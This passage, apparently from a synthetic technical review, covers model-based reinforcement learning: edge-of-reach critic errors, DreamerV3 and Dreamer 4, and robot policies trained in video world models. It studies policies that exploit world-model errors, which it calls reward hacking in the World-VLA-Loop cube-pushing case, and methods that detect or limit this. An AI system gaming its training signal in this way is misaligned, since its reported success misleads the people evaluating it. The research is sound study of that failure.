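- Stepping right from square 0 then has a target of 0 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.1.

Since 8.1 is more than 5, the agent leaves the only square that gives a reward. Repeating the rollout doesn't help, even though the model correctly predicts zero reward, because the rollout always stops before the agent can act in square 2. A three-step rollout would train the critic there, but the same problem would then occur at square 3.

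In a neural network, the false value can also grow, as in the two-state example from van Hasselt and colleagues. If the network's estimate for square 2 is always 1.2 times its estimate for square 1, each round of training multiplies the estimate for square 1 by 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08. After 300 rounds, it is more than ten billion times its original size.

MAD-TD used a model to supply the actions missing from real data. Short offline rollouts also supply those actions, but they lead to new states from which the agent never acts. An online agent can partly fix this because the real states it visits enter the replay buffer and can become starting points for later rollouts. This may be why true dynamics helped MBPO in the earlier online test but caused a collapse in the offline setting.

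### Evidence for the edge-of-reach explanation

Sims and colleagues built a small two-dimensional environment in which the agent moves from point to point. They trained it on ten-step rollouts of the true dynamics, though a full episode lasted 30 steps. Performance rose for about 25 rounds of training. The policy then began to head for places the critic had never trained on, and by the end it ignored the reward. When the researchers inserted the correct values at edge-of-reach states only, 0.4% of the states used in training, the agent learned the task. Since they changed nothing else about the agent, this is strong evidence that wrong values at those states had caused the failure.

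They also looked for signs of exploitation with ordinary learned models. Without any penalty, the critic's values passed 10 billion. To produce values that large, predicted rewards would have had to be about 100 million per step. They averaged between 2 and 5 on the three datasets checked, and were no higher than the true rewards, so inflated rewards can't explain the critic's values. But this check doesn't rule out harmful errors in the predicted next states, because a wrong state with a modest reward can still have a very inaccurate value.

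RAVL, short for Reach-Aware Value Learning, drops the penalty on the model's uncertainty and makes the critic cautious instead. It trains N critics, usually ten, and uses the lowest of their estimates in every target:

target = r + γ × min over i of Q_i(s′, π(s′)).

In the corridor, ten untrained critics might give square 2 values between −6 and 10. With the lowest estimate, stepping right from square 1 has a value of −5.4, so the agent stays in square 0. In states with plenty of training data, the critics mostly agree, so taking the minimum lowers the value estimates only slightly. RAVL also includes a term that encourages the critics to differ, because the minimum is still too high if they all make the same overestimate.

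RAVL kept working with the true dynamics and roughly matched the best penalty methods with learned models. It still needed tuning. On one walker dataset, Sims and colleagues set the weight of the diversity term to 1 for the learned model and 200 for the true dynamics.

The RAVL paper concludes that earlier penalties worked by accident, because a model tends to be uncertain far from the data, where edge-of-reach states also tend to be. The correlation between MOPO's penalty and the disagreement among RAVL's critics was 0.49, 0.43 and 0.27 on three datasets. The two measures overlap somewhat, but even at the highest correlation, one accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the other. The penalties may well have discouraged visits to edge-of-reach states, but these correlations don't show that this was their main effect.

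### Values and rewards for impossible states

Edge-of-reach states are real states that the critic hasn't learned about. A flawed model can also send the agent to states that don't exist. Aminmansour, Jafferjee and colleagues (2020) studied this problem in *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models*, first released as *Hallucinating Value*. They hypothesized that an agent learns worse when it updates the values of real states toward the values of simulated ones.

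One test used BorderWorld, a grid with a goal in the centre and a border that the agent can never enter. The model had one deliberate flaw, which was that it predicted the agent could step into the border. The agent's value estimate for every state started at 1, the same as the reward at the goal. The agent could lower the false values of ordinary squares by visiting them, but it could never visit the border squares, so those values stayed high. Planning spread them to the neighbouring squares, and the agent kept trying to enter the border instead of moving toward the goal.

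Three versions of Dyna that used imagined states in the targets for real ones all failed to learn properly. Two versions that predicted backwards succeeded. One of them starts from a real state, imagines a sequence of n steps that could have led there, and gives the first imagined state the target

predicted rewards along the way + γ^n × value of the real state.

The only value in this target is for a state the agent has actually visited. This approach extends the one-step backward predictions that van Hasselt and colleagues proposed.

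BorderWorld's artificial border and high starting values made failure likely. But with models learned from data, the same three versions also did worse on two of three standard tasks than learning without a model. Refitting the model during training helped some versions, but Aminmansour and colleagues point out that it won't reliably fix values that are too low, such as the value of the jump. An offline agent also can't use experience to correct values that are too high.

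Training also requires a reward for each impossible state the model generates, but the environment can't supply one. *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (Talvitie, 2018) returned to the game in which a spaceship shoots at targets. The reward is -1 for firing, 20 for hitting a bullseye, and 10 for hitting another part of a target. In this version, the model predicts each pixel from a surrounding patch that is too small to show the bullet about to hit, so the model draws a malformed explosion that the real game never produces.

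A reward function written from the rules of the game checks for the correct explosions. The malformed image contains none, so the function gives no points for the hit, and in the model the agent loses 1 unit of reward for firing and gains nothing. Planning with this function failed even though it is perfectly accurate in every real state. For this model, the most useful reward for the malformed image is 20, because the agent would have hit a bullseye in the real game.

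Talvitie ran the model and the game side by side with the same actions, and trained the reward function to match each imagined image to the reward the game gave at that step. The quantity to minimise is

Σ γ^(t−1) × E|R(s_t, a_t) − R̂(z_t, a_t)|,

where s_t is the real state and z_t the imagined one. Together with Talvitie's earlier method for training a model on its own flawed predictions, this brought performance close to that of planning with a perfect model. The guarantee covers only deterministic environments and action sequences chosen without looking at the state. Offline, a similar comparison would only be possible for action sequences already in the dataset.

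MOReL assigns the worst possible outcome to any state and action on which its networks disagree, which removes the need to interpret strange states. This is safe, but in Talvitie's game it would stop the agent from firing if the networks disagreed about the shape of the explosion, even though firing was the right choice.

### How much of the harm is critic error?

On D4RL's simulated robots, untrained critic values probably caused much of the harm that researchers had blamed on the model. The true-dynamics test shows that these values can ruin learning on their own. It doesn't show how much the model's errors contributed in the original experiments, because it removed those errors and the penalties together. RAVL is better evidence on this point, because it did well with learned models and no penalty for model error.

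Sims and colleagues acknowledge that models for these benchmarks are very accurate, so model error could matter more elsewhere. Their own tests on image-based tasks suggest that it does, because RAVL did better there with the model-uncertainty penalty kept in. The true-dynamics test also used the common procedure based on MBPO and SAC. Kidambi and colleagues trained MOReL's policy with natural policy gradient instead, so the collapse may not apply to MOReL as published. Their unprotected agent also got worse with training under that algorithm. This may have been real exploitation of model errors, but they didn't report whether the agent's predicted return kept rising.

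If short rollouts leave too much to the critic, longer ones might help. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* extends the analysis by Sims and colleagues and proposes a method called NEUBAY, which has no uncertainty penalty and often uses rollouts of 64 to 512 steps. Over H steps, the critic's target becomes

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(H−1)r_H + γ^H × critic's estimate at the end.

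With γ = 0.99, the critic's estimate has a weight of 0.95 after 5 steps, 0.53 after 64 and 0.006 after 512, so an error in that estimate at the end of a very long rollout barely affects the value at the start. The rest of the target depends on the model's predictions, so NEUBAY ends a rollout when its networks disagree too much. Across 33 datasets, it performed about as well as the leading cautious methods and set new records on seven. Versions with short rollouts failed because the critic severely overestimated values, which supports the edge-of-reach explanation.

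NEUBAY also treats uncertainty differently from MOPO. Suppose a slot machine has two arms, and the dataset contains only the left one, which pays half the time. With a large enough penalty on the unknown arm, an agent will always pull the left one. NEUBAY instead trains a policy with memory across many plausible models, some in which the right arm is better and some in which it is worse. After deployment, the policy tries the right arm briefly and keeps whichever pays more. It does slightly worse than the cautious policy if the right arm is bad, and much better if it is good. But it has to experiment after deployment, which could be a serious drawback in a hospital that chose offline learning to avoid experimenting on patients.

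## Agents trained only on imagined experience: the Dreamer line

The Dreamer agents' policies train entirely on a world model's predictions, and the agents are among the strongest in reinforcement learning, so a high share of synthetic data does not seem to be harmful in itself. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, ran the third version, DreamerV3, on more than 150 tasks with the same settings. It matched or beat most of the specialised methods in the comparison.

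DreamerV3 keeps collecting real experience while it learns. Its successor, Dreamer 4, learned to play Minecraft from recordings alone, so it could not correct its mistakes during training by playing the real game.

### How DreamerV3 learns

DreamerV3's world model works on a compressed state. An encoder turns each image or list of sensor readings into a set of discrete codes, and a recurrent network keeps a memory of earlier steps. Given the memory and an action, the model predicts the next codes, the reward and whether the episode continues. During training, a decoder reconstructs the original observation, so the codes must retain most of the information in it.

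The agent repeats the following loop.

1. The policy acts in the real environment, and the agent stores the experience in its replay buffer.
2. The program assembles a batch of 16 sequences, each 64 steps long. The newest experience goes in first, and random older sequences fill the rest.
3. The world model trains on this batch.
4. Starting from encoded states in the batch, the policy acts inside the model for 15 steps.
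5. The policy and critic train on these imagined rollouts.

The critic estimates the rewards beyond the 15-step rollout, which can make up most of a state's value. DreamerV3 uses a discount factor of γ = 0.997, which gives an effective horizon of about 333 steps. If every step earns a reward of 1, a state is worth about 333, of which at most 15 comes from the rollout and the rest from the critic.

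The critic also trains on real sequences from the replay buffer, with a loss weight of 0.3 compared with 1 for imagined sequences. If both losses are averages over steps, imagined data makes up about 77% of the critic's training by weight and all of the policy's.

### Results on tasks where MBPO failed

An earlier version of the work, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), gives scores for individual tasks in the DeepMind Control Suite. With sensor readings as input, DreamerV3 averaged 754 points out of 1,000 over 18 tasks after 500,000 steps, against 733 for D4PG, the best model-free method in the table. (The table swaps the labels of the mean and the median.)

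Even the repaired MBPO stalled on both hopper tasks. DreamerV3 scored 576 on hopper-stand and 113 on hopper-hop, while D4PG scored 762 and 80. With images as input and a million steps, DreamerV3 reached 903 and 227. It also scored 811 on walking and 617 on running with the four-legged robot, two more tasks on which the original MBPO never improved.

DreamerV3's discrete codes may help here. MBPO's bell curves represented sudden contacts poorly, whereas a set of codes can give separate probabilities to "touching the ground" and "in the air". But the two agents differ in many other ways, and nobody in these studies swapped only this part. The comparison also leaves out the humanoid, which accounts for three of MBPO's seven failures but isn't among DreamerV3's 20 control tasks.

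DreamerV3 was also the first agent to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human data or a hand-designed series of easier tasks. Every training run found at least one diamond within 100 million steps. Even by the end of training, however, the agents obtained a diamond in only 0.4% of episodes.

### What limits exploitation in DreamerV3

These results show that training a policy only on synthetic data doesn't have to ruin it. They don't show which part of DreamerV3 prevents exploitation, because Hafner and colleagues didn't test longer rollouts or a world model that stops learning.

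Ha and Schmidhuber suspected that their Doom controller exploited its world model partly because it could read the model's hidden state. DreamerV3's policy reads the same kind of state and still learns well, so this access evidently isn't enough to cause serious harm when the rest of the training procedure is different.

Short rollouts from real states probably help, as they do in MBPO, but they can't fully prevent exploitation because the critic can still spread the value of a false reward to distant states. Constantly refitting the model may help more. When the policy exploits a model error and fails in the real environment, that failure enters the next training batches ahead of older data. In the control tasks, the 2023 version's settings work out to one training update for every four environment steps, whereas MBPO makes 20 updates per step. DreamerV3's policy therefore has far fewer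 updates to exploit an error before new data arrives.

This isn't because DreamerV3 uses much less synthetic data than MBPO. If a rollout starts from each of the 1,024 steps in a batch, one DreamerV3 update uses about 15,000 imagined steps. That is about 3,800 for every real step, compared with about 4,860 for MBPO's critic. DreamerV3 processes the data in fewer, larger updates than MBPO.

Hafner and colleagues found that DreamerV3 performed better with more updates per real step, across the range they tested, on Crafter, a simplified survival game, and on a task in a 3D maze environment. This is some evidence against exploitation, since a policy that was already exploiting the model should get worse with more practice in it. However, the world model also trained more in these runs, so its predictions may have improved too.

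DreamerV3 also trains its policy and its world model on separate objectives. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil point out that ALM, which failed on six control tasks, uses a single objective for both. A policy that can influence the model's training might make the model's predictions more favourable instead of improving its own behaviour. This could have contributed to ALM's failure, though they didn't test it.

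Finally, DreamerV3 avoids the fault that made MBPO's predicted rewards collapse. It compresses large sensor readings with the function

symlog(x) = sign(x) × ln(|x| + 1),

which turns 1,000 into 6.9 but leaves 0.1 almost unchanged. Its reward predictor chooses among a range of possible values, so the size of its training signal doesn't depend on the size of the reward. Large readings therefore can't easily drown out a small reward.

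In DreamerV3's ablations on 14 tasks, removing its method of predicting rewards and values lowered average performance, and changing the balance of the world model's training objective had the largest effect. These results support the view that DreamerV3 succeeds partly because its predictions are good. However, the ablations measured only scores in the real environment, so they can't show whether the agent exploited the model's errors less or learned better in general.

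In another ablation, Hafner and colleagues stopped either the reconstruction task or the reward and value predictions from shaping DreamerV3's compressed state. The agent depended mainly on reconstruction, the more general task of describing the whole observation. This result complicates the usual and sensible advice to address objective mismatch by training the model to predict what matters for reward.

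### Taking away the agent's own data

In *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025) came closest to testing constant correction. They trained DreamerV3 on 31 control, robot-arm and simple video-game tasks, and compared three agents. The active agent learned in the usual way. The passive agent collected no experience itself and trained on everything the active agent had collected. The tandem agent received the same batches as the active agent, in the same order, but its networks started from different random weights.

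All three agents kept refitting their world models. The passive and tandem agents lacked only data from their own policies, yet they often did worse. In a small maze, the active agent reached the goal and the other two failed. The two offline agents had gone into parts of the maze that their models' training data covered less well. The states on the active agent's final route appeared in its data a median of 650 times, compared with 54.5 for the passive agent's route and 37 for the tandem agent's.

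In one of these places, the passive agent's model reconstructed an image with the ball near the goal, although the ball was far away. This resembles the drift toward familiar states in *Biased Dreams*.

Chen and colleagues also compared the critic's estimate at the start of an episode with the discounted reward the agent then received. On four tasks they examined closely, the offline agents' critics tended to predict high returns for episodes that earned little, and their errors were larger than the active agent's throughout training. This pattern is consistent with agents exploiting their world models' errors, which is how Chen and colleagues interpret it.

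But the measurement can't show whether the critic's error comes from false rewards predicted by the model or from the edge-of-reach problem. On one robot-arm task, even the active agent's error was larger than the true return. Chen and colleagues suggest comparing predicted rewards with real ones instead, which would test the model more directly, but they leave this for later work.

A further experiment separated the effect of the policy from that of the model by giving the tandem agent an exact copy of the active agent's world model at every training step. The tandem agent did almost as well as the active one on hopper-hop, but still did much worse on a task with a four-legged body. A model that is good enough for one policy can therefore be inadequate for another, even when both policies learn the same task. The active agent's data corrected the model in the states that agent visited, but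 the tandem agent visited different ones.

The passive agent regained most of its lost performance with a modest amount of its own data. Chen and colleagues let it collect 2,000 real steps at regular intervals. When this added 10% to its dataset, it matched the active agent on the tasks where it had fallen behind. In another version, the agent collected data only when its model's error on new episodes was more than 1.35 times the error on its stored data. This version needed an average of 5.67% extra data across the 31 tasks.

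That second figure understates how much the agent interacted with the real environment. To decide whether it needed more data, the agent played four test episodes after every 5,000 steps of training. At 500 steps per episode, these tests took about 400,000 real steps over a full run, far more than the roughly 57,000 it added to its dataset. Chen and colleagues note that the tests could be less frequent.

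The kind of data mattered as well as the amount. Agents trained only on the second half of the active agent's experience, when it was already skilled, did even worse than agents trained on all of it. A skilled agent makes few mistakes, so the model gets little data on what happens after one. Data from an agent that explored for its own sake helped on many tasks. On harder tasks, such as running on four legs, much of that exploration was irrelevant, and data from an agent rewarded for both exploration and progress on the task worked better.

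### Dreamer 4 and the Minecraft recordings

Dreamer 4 does not interact with the environment during training. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained it on 2,541 hours of Minecraft recorded by paid players, with their mouse and keyboard actions. The aim was to obtain a diamond, which takes an experienced player about 20 minutes and 24,000 actions.

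Its world model is a video generator with 2 billion parameters. One part compresses each frame, and the other predicts the next compressed frame from up to 9.6 seconds of earlier frames and actions. The predictor turns random noise into a frame in four passes. It learns to output the clean frame directly, because the more usual training target produced small errors that built up in long videos. During generation, the program also slightly corrupts the earlier frames, which makes the predictor less sensitive to flaws in its own output.

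Training has three phases. In the first, the world model learns to predict the recordings. In the second, it also learns to imitate the players' actions and to predict rewards for 20 small tasks, such as mining a log or crafting a furnace. In the third, the world model is frozen, and the policy and critic train on imagined rollouts that start from recorded situations.

In the second phase, half of the training sequences show a player completing one of the tasks, which gives the policy more successes to imitate. The video predictor doesn't train on this half, which keeps it from becoming too optimistic. Suppose only 10% of recorded attempts at a task succeed. With equal numbers of ordinary attempts and successes, the predictor would be trained on data with a 55% success rate and would probably predict success too often.

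The predictor also isn't given the policy's task. In the recordings, a player who is trying to mine iron is more likely to end up with iron. A predictor given the task could learn to make iron appear whatever the policy did. Without the task as an input, the policy can change the predicted outcome only through its actions.

### Staying close to recorded behaviour

The policy has a further restraint that DreamerV3 lacks. Before imagination training begins, the program saves a frozen copy of the policy that imitates the players. It then penalises the new policy for departing from this copy, by

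0.3 × KL(new policy ‖ imitating policy),

averaged over the imagined states. KL divergence is large when the new policy often chooses actions that the players would almost never choose.

For example, suppose the imitating policy chooses some action 30% of the time. Raising this to 90% gives a divergence of about 0.8, if the remaining actions keep their relative proportions. If the imitating policy chose the action only 0.1% of the time, raising it to 90% gives a divergence of 5.9. The policy therefore incurs a small penalty for changing its preferences among common actions, and one about seven times larger for adopting a very rare action.

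This should limit exploitation, because the model was trained on few examples of rare actions and is more likely to be wrong about them. Unlike the penalties in MOPO and MOReL, it doesn't require an estimate of the model's uncertainty. However, it doesn't guard against errors in the model's predictions about common actions, and it penalises a useful new strategy as heavily as a trick that only works in the model. Small departures can also add up over 24,000 actions and take the agent into unfamiliar situations.

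The learning rule also limits the effect of the model's errors. It uses only whether an imagined action turned out better or worse than the critic expected, not by how much. An action with a wrongly predicted value of 1,000 is therefore reinforced no more strongly than one that is slightly better than expected. The false prediction still pushes the policy in the wrong direction, but its size can't dominate training.

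All of this is inference from the design. Hafner and colleagues didn't train a version without the penalty, so their experiments don't measure how much exploitation it prevented.

### Success and failure in the real game

In testing, Dreamer 4 played 1,000 real 60-minute games, each in a new random world. The table compares its results with those of the same agent before imagination training, when it could only imitate the players.

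| Item obtained | Imitation only | After imagination training |
|---|---|---|
| Stone pickaxe | 89.4% | 90.1% |
| Iron ore | 62.9% | 66.7% |
| Iron ingot | 27.8% | 39.5% |
| Iron pickaxe | 16.9% | 29.0% |
| Diamond | 0.0% | 0.7% |

Practice inside the model clearly helped in the real game. The improvement for the iron pickaxe is more than six times its standard error, so it is very unlikely that the agent just happened to get easier worlds. In successful games, the agent also got the iron pickaxe sooner, after an average of 13.3 minutes instead of 17.0. If the policy had mainly learned to exploit the model, these results should have got worse.

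The agent still failed to find a diamond in 993 of the 1,000 games. In most of those games it never got an iron pickaxe, but even when it did, it found a diamond only about one time in 40. Its diamond rate can't be compared directly with DreamerV3's 0.4%, because DreamerV3 used simplified crafting commands, broke blocks faster and had 30 minutes per game, but started without any human examples.

The researchers also wrote a fixed list of goals for Dreamer 4 to follow during the test, beginning with ten logs and ending with diamonds. Each goal was fairly short, which may have left the policy less room to exploit the model's errors than a single reward for a diamond would have.

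Exploitation of the model's errors might explain some of the failures, but the published results aren't enough to tell. Hafner and colleagues report how often the policy succeeded in the real game, but not how often it succeeded inside the model. Knowing both rates would show whether the policy had learned ways of doing the tasks that only worked in imagination.

A person tested the world model by playing inside it and completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or rowing a boat, compared with 5 in the best earlier Minecraft model. That earlier model often added large structures after the player had placed a few blocks. A policy rewarded for building could easily have exploited this error by placing a few blocks and waiting.

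Dreamer 4's model has subtler faults. Items in the inventory are sometimes unclear or change over time, and the model's memory covers only the last 9.6 seconds. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video*, distinguish between a video that looks coherent from frame to frame and one that depicts a consistent underlying world. If wood in the inventory slowly turned into iron, the video could still look coherent from frame to frame, but the underlying world would be inconsistent. A human player building a wall would probably ignore such a fault, whereas an optimiser could learn to rely on it.

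In DreamerV3, the next real games would show that the trick doesn't work, but Dreamer 4 can keep practising it until training ends. The recordings may not help much either, because they mostly show skilled players, and Chen and colleagues found that skilled behaviour alone was a poor basis for training.

Hafner and colleagues suggest adding a small amount of corrective real play in future work. If the 10% that helped DreamerV3 were also enough here, Dreamer 4 would need about 250 hours, but the two agents are so different that this is only a rough guide. That much play would be easy to collect in Minecraft, where the 1,000 test games already provide about 1,000 hours of the agent's own play. On a physical robot, the same amount of practice would be slow and could be dangerous.

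## Robot policies trained in video world models

When a robot arm practices a task, a person has to watch it and put the objects back after every attempt. To avoid this work, several research groups in 2026 trained robot policies inside models that generate video of what the robot's actions would do. The robots got better at real tasks, but the generated videos often showed a robot succeeding when it would really have failed. Most of the new methods try to limit the effect of these false successes.

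The policies are vision-language-action (VLA) models, large neural networks that take camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the cup on the plate", and output a short sequence of movements. They first learn by imitating human demonstrations. These contain few mistakes, so the policies learn little about how to avoid or correct their own. With reinforcement learning, they can learn this from their own attempts.

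Many of the new systems use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which is also common in training language models. From one starting image, the policy makes a group of attempts, often eight, inside the video model. A reward model scores each attempt from its generated frames, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. An attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes the actions in attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those in the other attempts less likely.

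If two of eight attempts succeed, GRPO gives each success an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If one of those successes is false, training reinforces it as strongly as the true one. GRPO has no critic, so the edge-of-reach problem can't arise from untrained critic values. As with the Doom agent, an inflated score must come from the world model or from the network that judges its output.

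### How an imagined success can be false

A video model's predictions can fail to reflect a small error in the robot's actions. *World-VLA-Loop* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) found that existing models often showed the gripper picking up an object it had narrowly missed. This mistake is easy to make because a near miss and a good grasp look almost the same until the arm lifts.

They dealt with this by collecting near misses on purpose. For each new task, they fine-tuned their model on about 50 successful attempts and 50 that failed by a small margin. They then replayed recorded actions in the model and checked whether the outcome in the video matched the real one. It matched in 90% to 92% of cases on three tasks. When they left the near misses out of the training data, the match rate fell to between 54% and 66%.

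The training data can also contain too many successes. In *VLAW*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested a model they had fine-tuned on expert demonstrations. They replayed 50 short recordings in which the robot touched an object, 30 successful and 20 not. The model got 28 of the successes right but showed 11 of the failures as successes. After they added the robot's own attempts to the training data, it showed only one failure as a success, but it missed four successes instead of two.

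These error rates matter a great deal when the policy usually fails. Suppose a policy really succeeds in 20 of 100 attempts. With the first model's error rates, about 19 of the 20 successes and 44 of the 80 failures would look like successes, so about 70% of the imagined successes would be false. With the second model's error rates, about 19% would be false.

Both tests used recorded actions, which had not been chosen to exploit the model's errors. A policy trained in the model can learn to favor the actions that most often produce false successes, so the error rate can rise during training.

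### WoVR's controls on imagined practice

*WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) defines hallucination as consistent differences between what the video model shows and what would really happen, when the policy and the model keep reacting to each other. The paper explains that compounding error and distribution shift make these differences worse. This definition covers more than exploitation, since a video can be systematically wrong before any policy has learned to exploit its errors.

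WoVR tries to control hallucination in three ways. The first is a more stable video model, a general video generator with about 5 billion parameters adapted to take robot actions as input. It always receives the first frame of the attempt along with the most recent ones, which keeps objects from drifting or disappearing. As in Dreamer 4, training adds a little noise to the recent frames so the model learns to handle its own imperfect output.

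The second is to start some imagined attempts partway through the task. For each task, Jiang and colleagues estimated when the original policy usually starts to go wrong, and began these attempts from real frames recorded just before that point, much as MBPO branches from states in the replay buffer. The policy can then practise grasping an object without the model first having to generate the whole approach to it.

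The third is to refit the model once during training. The original policy collects real attempts, the model trains on them, and the policy trains in the model. The improved policy then collects a smaller set of real attempts, and the model trains on those too before the policy resumes training. The Dyna loop refits its model far more often, but each round of data collection on a real robot takes a person's time.

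Jiang and colleagues tested WoVR on LIBERO, a simulated set of robot-arm tasks that stood in for the real environment. Each method could use 2,500 attempts in LIBERO for each group of ten tasks. The starting policy, which had imitated one demonstration per task, had an average success rate of 40.5%. WoVR raised this to 69.5%, compared with 44.6% for GRPO without a world model and 50.9% for WMPO, an earlier method that trains in a video model without these controls. On the group with the longest tasks, WoVR raised success from 13.8% to 35.8%, while WMPO made no difference.

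The ablations cover two of the four groups of tasks.

| Version | Spatial tasks | Object tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 63.6% | 36.4% | 50.0% |
| Model fitted once, to 1,500 attempts by the original policy | 75.4% | 76.2% | 75.8% |
| Model fitted once, to 2,500 attempts by the original policy | 77.8% | 77.2% | 77.5% |
| Refitted model, but all imagined attempts start at the beginning | 81.6% | 77.8% | 79.7% |
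| Full WoVR | 84.2% | 80.8% | 82.5% |

Most of the improvement came without refitting. The last 1,000 attempts added 1.7 points when the original policy collected them, but 6.7 points when the improved policy did. This fits Chen, Shi and colleagues' results with DreamerV3, where a policy needed some of its own data to correct its model. Starting partway through the task added 2.8 points, a gain small enough that a repeat of the experiment might not show it.

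### The gap between imagined and real success

Jiang and colleagues also plotted the policy's success rate in the video model and in LIBERO during training. Before the refit, success in the model could keep rising while success in LIBERO lagged behind, but afterward the two curves were closer together. This is direct evidence that the policy was learning behavior that worked better in the model than in LIBERO, and that data from the policy helped correct the model.

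The gap is a weaker sign of exploitation than the one in ME-TRPO, where real return fell while predicted return rose. In WoVR, the policy was still improving in LIBERO, but by less than the model predicted. Some of the gap could come from a model that overestimated every policy's performance, but that alone wouldn't explain why the gap grew during training.

On real robots, WoVR raised average success on three tasks from 51.1% to 80.0% with a Franka arm, and on three other tasks from 15.5% to 28.9% with a cheaper Piper arm. Each average covers 90 trials. The Franka improvement is more than four times its standard error and the Piper improvement is a little over twice its standard error, so neither is likely to be due to chance. WMPO reached 64.5% with the Franka arm and 18.9% with the Piper arm. The gain on the Piper arm may be smaller partly because its sensors measure the arm's position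 less accurately.

For these real-robot tests, the researchers collected varied data at the start, using copies of the policy saved at different stages of its imitation training. They did not refit the model with the improved policy's data because it would have taken too long. The real-robot results therefore show that practice in a fixed video model can help a physical robot, but WoVR's evidence for refitting comes only from simulation.

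### Longer tasks and smoother exploration

In *WoVR+*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) extended the method to robots with several cameras and to longer tasks. They tested it on packing a phone, which takes about 70 seconds and has four stages: positioning the box, placing the phone, turning the lid over and passing it to the other gripper, and closing the box.

When the model generated the whole task from the beginning, it increasingly overestimated how often the policy completed the later stages. Its estimates were more accurate when each stage started from real frames, so Zhou and colleagues let the policy practise each stage separately, with its own reward. They compared several versions, testing each in 20 real trials.

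| Imagined practice | Closed the box after reaching the last stage | Completed the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 6 of 7 | 30% |
| Whole task, one reward at the end | 10 of 11 | 50% |
| Whole task, a reward for each stage | 11 of 16 | 55% |
| Last stage only | 10 of 10 | 50% |
| Separate stages, sampled as often as the policy reached them | 4 of 18 | 20% |
| Separate stages, sampled equally | 15 of 16 | 75% |

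The version that scored 20% did worse than the version with no imagined practice. It used the same world model and rewards as the best version, so an error in the model can't easily explain the difference. It practised the last stage less, and its skill there seems to have declined while training improved its skill at the earlier ones. Imagined practice can therefore make a policy worse just by being badly distributed across the stages.

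The other main change in WoVR+ is how the policy explores. GRPO needs some randomness in the policy's actions, or all the attempts in a group would be the same. Adding independent noise to each movement makes the arm shake, which is unlike anything in the model's training data. WoVR+ instead adds the same random shift to every movement in a short sequence, so the arm tries a slightly different path but still moves smoothly.

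In a simulated task in which the robot adjusts a bottle, success from random starting positions rose from 70.7% to 91.8% with shared noise, but only to 74.2% with independent noise. Shared noise may work better because smooth movements cause fewer errors in the video. But shaky movements could slow learning even in a perfect simulator, and Zhou and colleagues didn't compare the two kinds of noise in one.

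They did compare practice in different world models with practice in the original simulator, keeping the policy and the training method the same.

| Where the policy practised | Adjusting a bottle | Clicking a bell |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (imitation only) | 70.7% | 72.7% |
| Ctrl-World, an earlier video model | 76.6% | 78.5% |
| WoVR's model, adapted to three cameras | 83.2% | 90.6% |
| WoVR+ | 91.8% | 93.8% |
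| The simulator, with the same budget of simulator attempts | 68.8% | 79.3% |
| The simulator, with no limit on attempts | 94.5% | 98.8% |

The policy trained in the best video model scored within three to five points of one given unlimited practice in the simulator. All of the training data was synthetic in every video model, so the differences in results between them must come from the models themselves.

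WoVR+ also improved one policy on six real tasks with a two-armed robot, from 39.2% to 55.8% on average. The world model was trained on 120 real attempts per task, and the robot collected no further data while the policy trained.

### Giving doubtful successes less weight

A training procedure can try to detect hallucinations instead of preventing them. In *HaWMPO*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a separate network to estimate how unreliable each eight-frame piece of generated video is. They made its training data by replaying recorded actions in the world model and comparing the generated frames with the real ones. The comparison covered scene content, depth and movement, and included a general image-quality score. Once trained, the network needs only the generated frames, the actions and two reference images.

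The program then lowers the reward from R to

(1 − αH)R,

where H is the estimated hallucination, from 0 to 1, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The standard setting was α = 0.3.

That setting imposes a fairly small penalty. Suppose a group of eight attempts contains one true success with H = 0.1, one false success with H = 0.9, and six failures. With α = 0.3, the two successes receive rewards of 0.97 and 0.73. Their advantages are about 2.0 and 1.4, so training still reinforces the false success, though less strongly. With α = 1, the false success receives a reward of 0.1 and a slightly negative advantage.

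HaWMPO's penalty has no effect when a false success is the only success in its group. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the reduction in reward, so the advantage is about 2.6 whether the reward is 1 or 0.1. The penalty can therefore help a policy choose between successes but can't protect one that succeeds only by exploiting the model.

On three groups of LIBERO tasks, HaWMPO raised average success from 48.7% to 63.7%, while the same training without the penalty reached 60.9%. The penalty raised success by 8 points on the spatial tasks and 2.6 on the object tasks, but lowered it by 2.4 points on the third group, Goal. Setting the penalty strength α to 1 raised success on Goal from 61.6% to 66.2%, the best result for that group, so the right strength depends on the task. On a real G1 robot, success rose from 27 to 32 of 40 trials, a difference that could easily be chance.

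The version without the penalty is Chen and colleagues' reproduction of WoVR without its refit. It reached 49.6% on the object tasks, while the WoVR paper reports 76.2% for a similar version from almost the same starting point. Chen and colleagues stopped training after 200 steps, which might account for some of the difference. Results for these methods seem to depend heavily on the details of training.

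The test of the detector is more informative. People judged 18 of 50 pieces of generated video to be hallucinated. The detector gave a hallucinated piece a worse score than a sound one about 94% of the time. A standard measure of image quality did so only 31% of the time, worse than guessing. A sharp, attractive video is therefore no evidence that its events would really happen. But the detector was trained on recorded actions, so it may become less reliable as the policy changes, as the world model does.

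### Refitting the model on the policy's mistakes

World-VLA-Loop is the clearest example of exploitation among these systems. The policy had to push a cube into a dustpan. After its first round of practice, it tended to move the gripper in front of the cube, because the video model mispredicted what would happen there. Liu and colleagues call this reward hacking. In this report's terms it is model exploitation, because the error was in the video model's predictions rather than in the goal.

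The researchers then ran the policy on the real robot, added its successes and near misses to the training data, and fitted the world model again. The policy trained in the new model pushed the cube more precisely. The table gives success rates over 30 real trials per task.

| Policy | Placing a cup | Pushing a cube |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 13.3% | 26.7% |
| After practice in the first model | 36.7% | 40.0% |
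| After practice in the refitted model | 50.0% | 53.3% |

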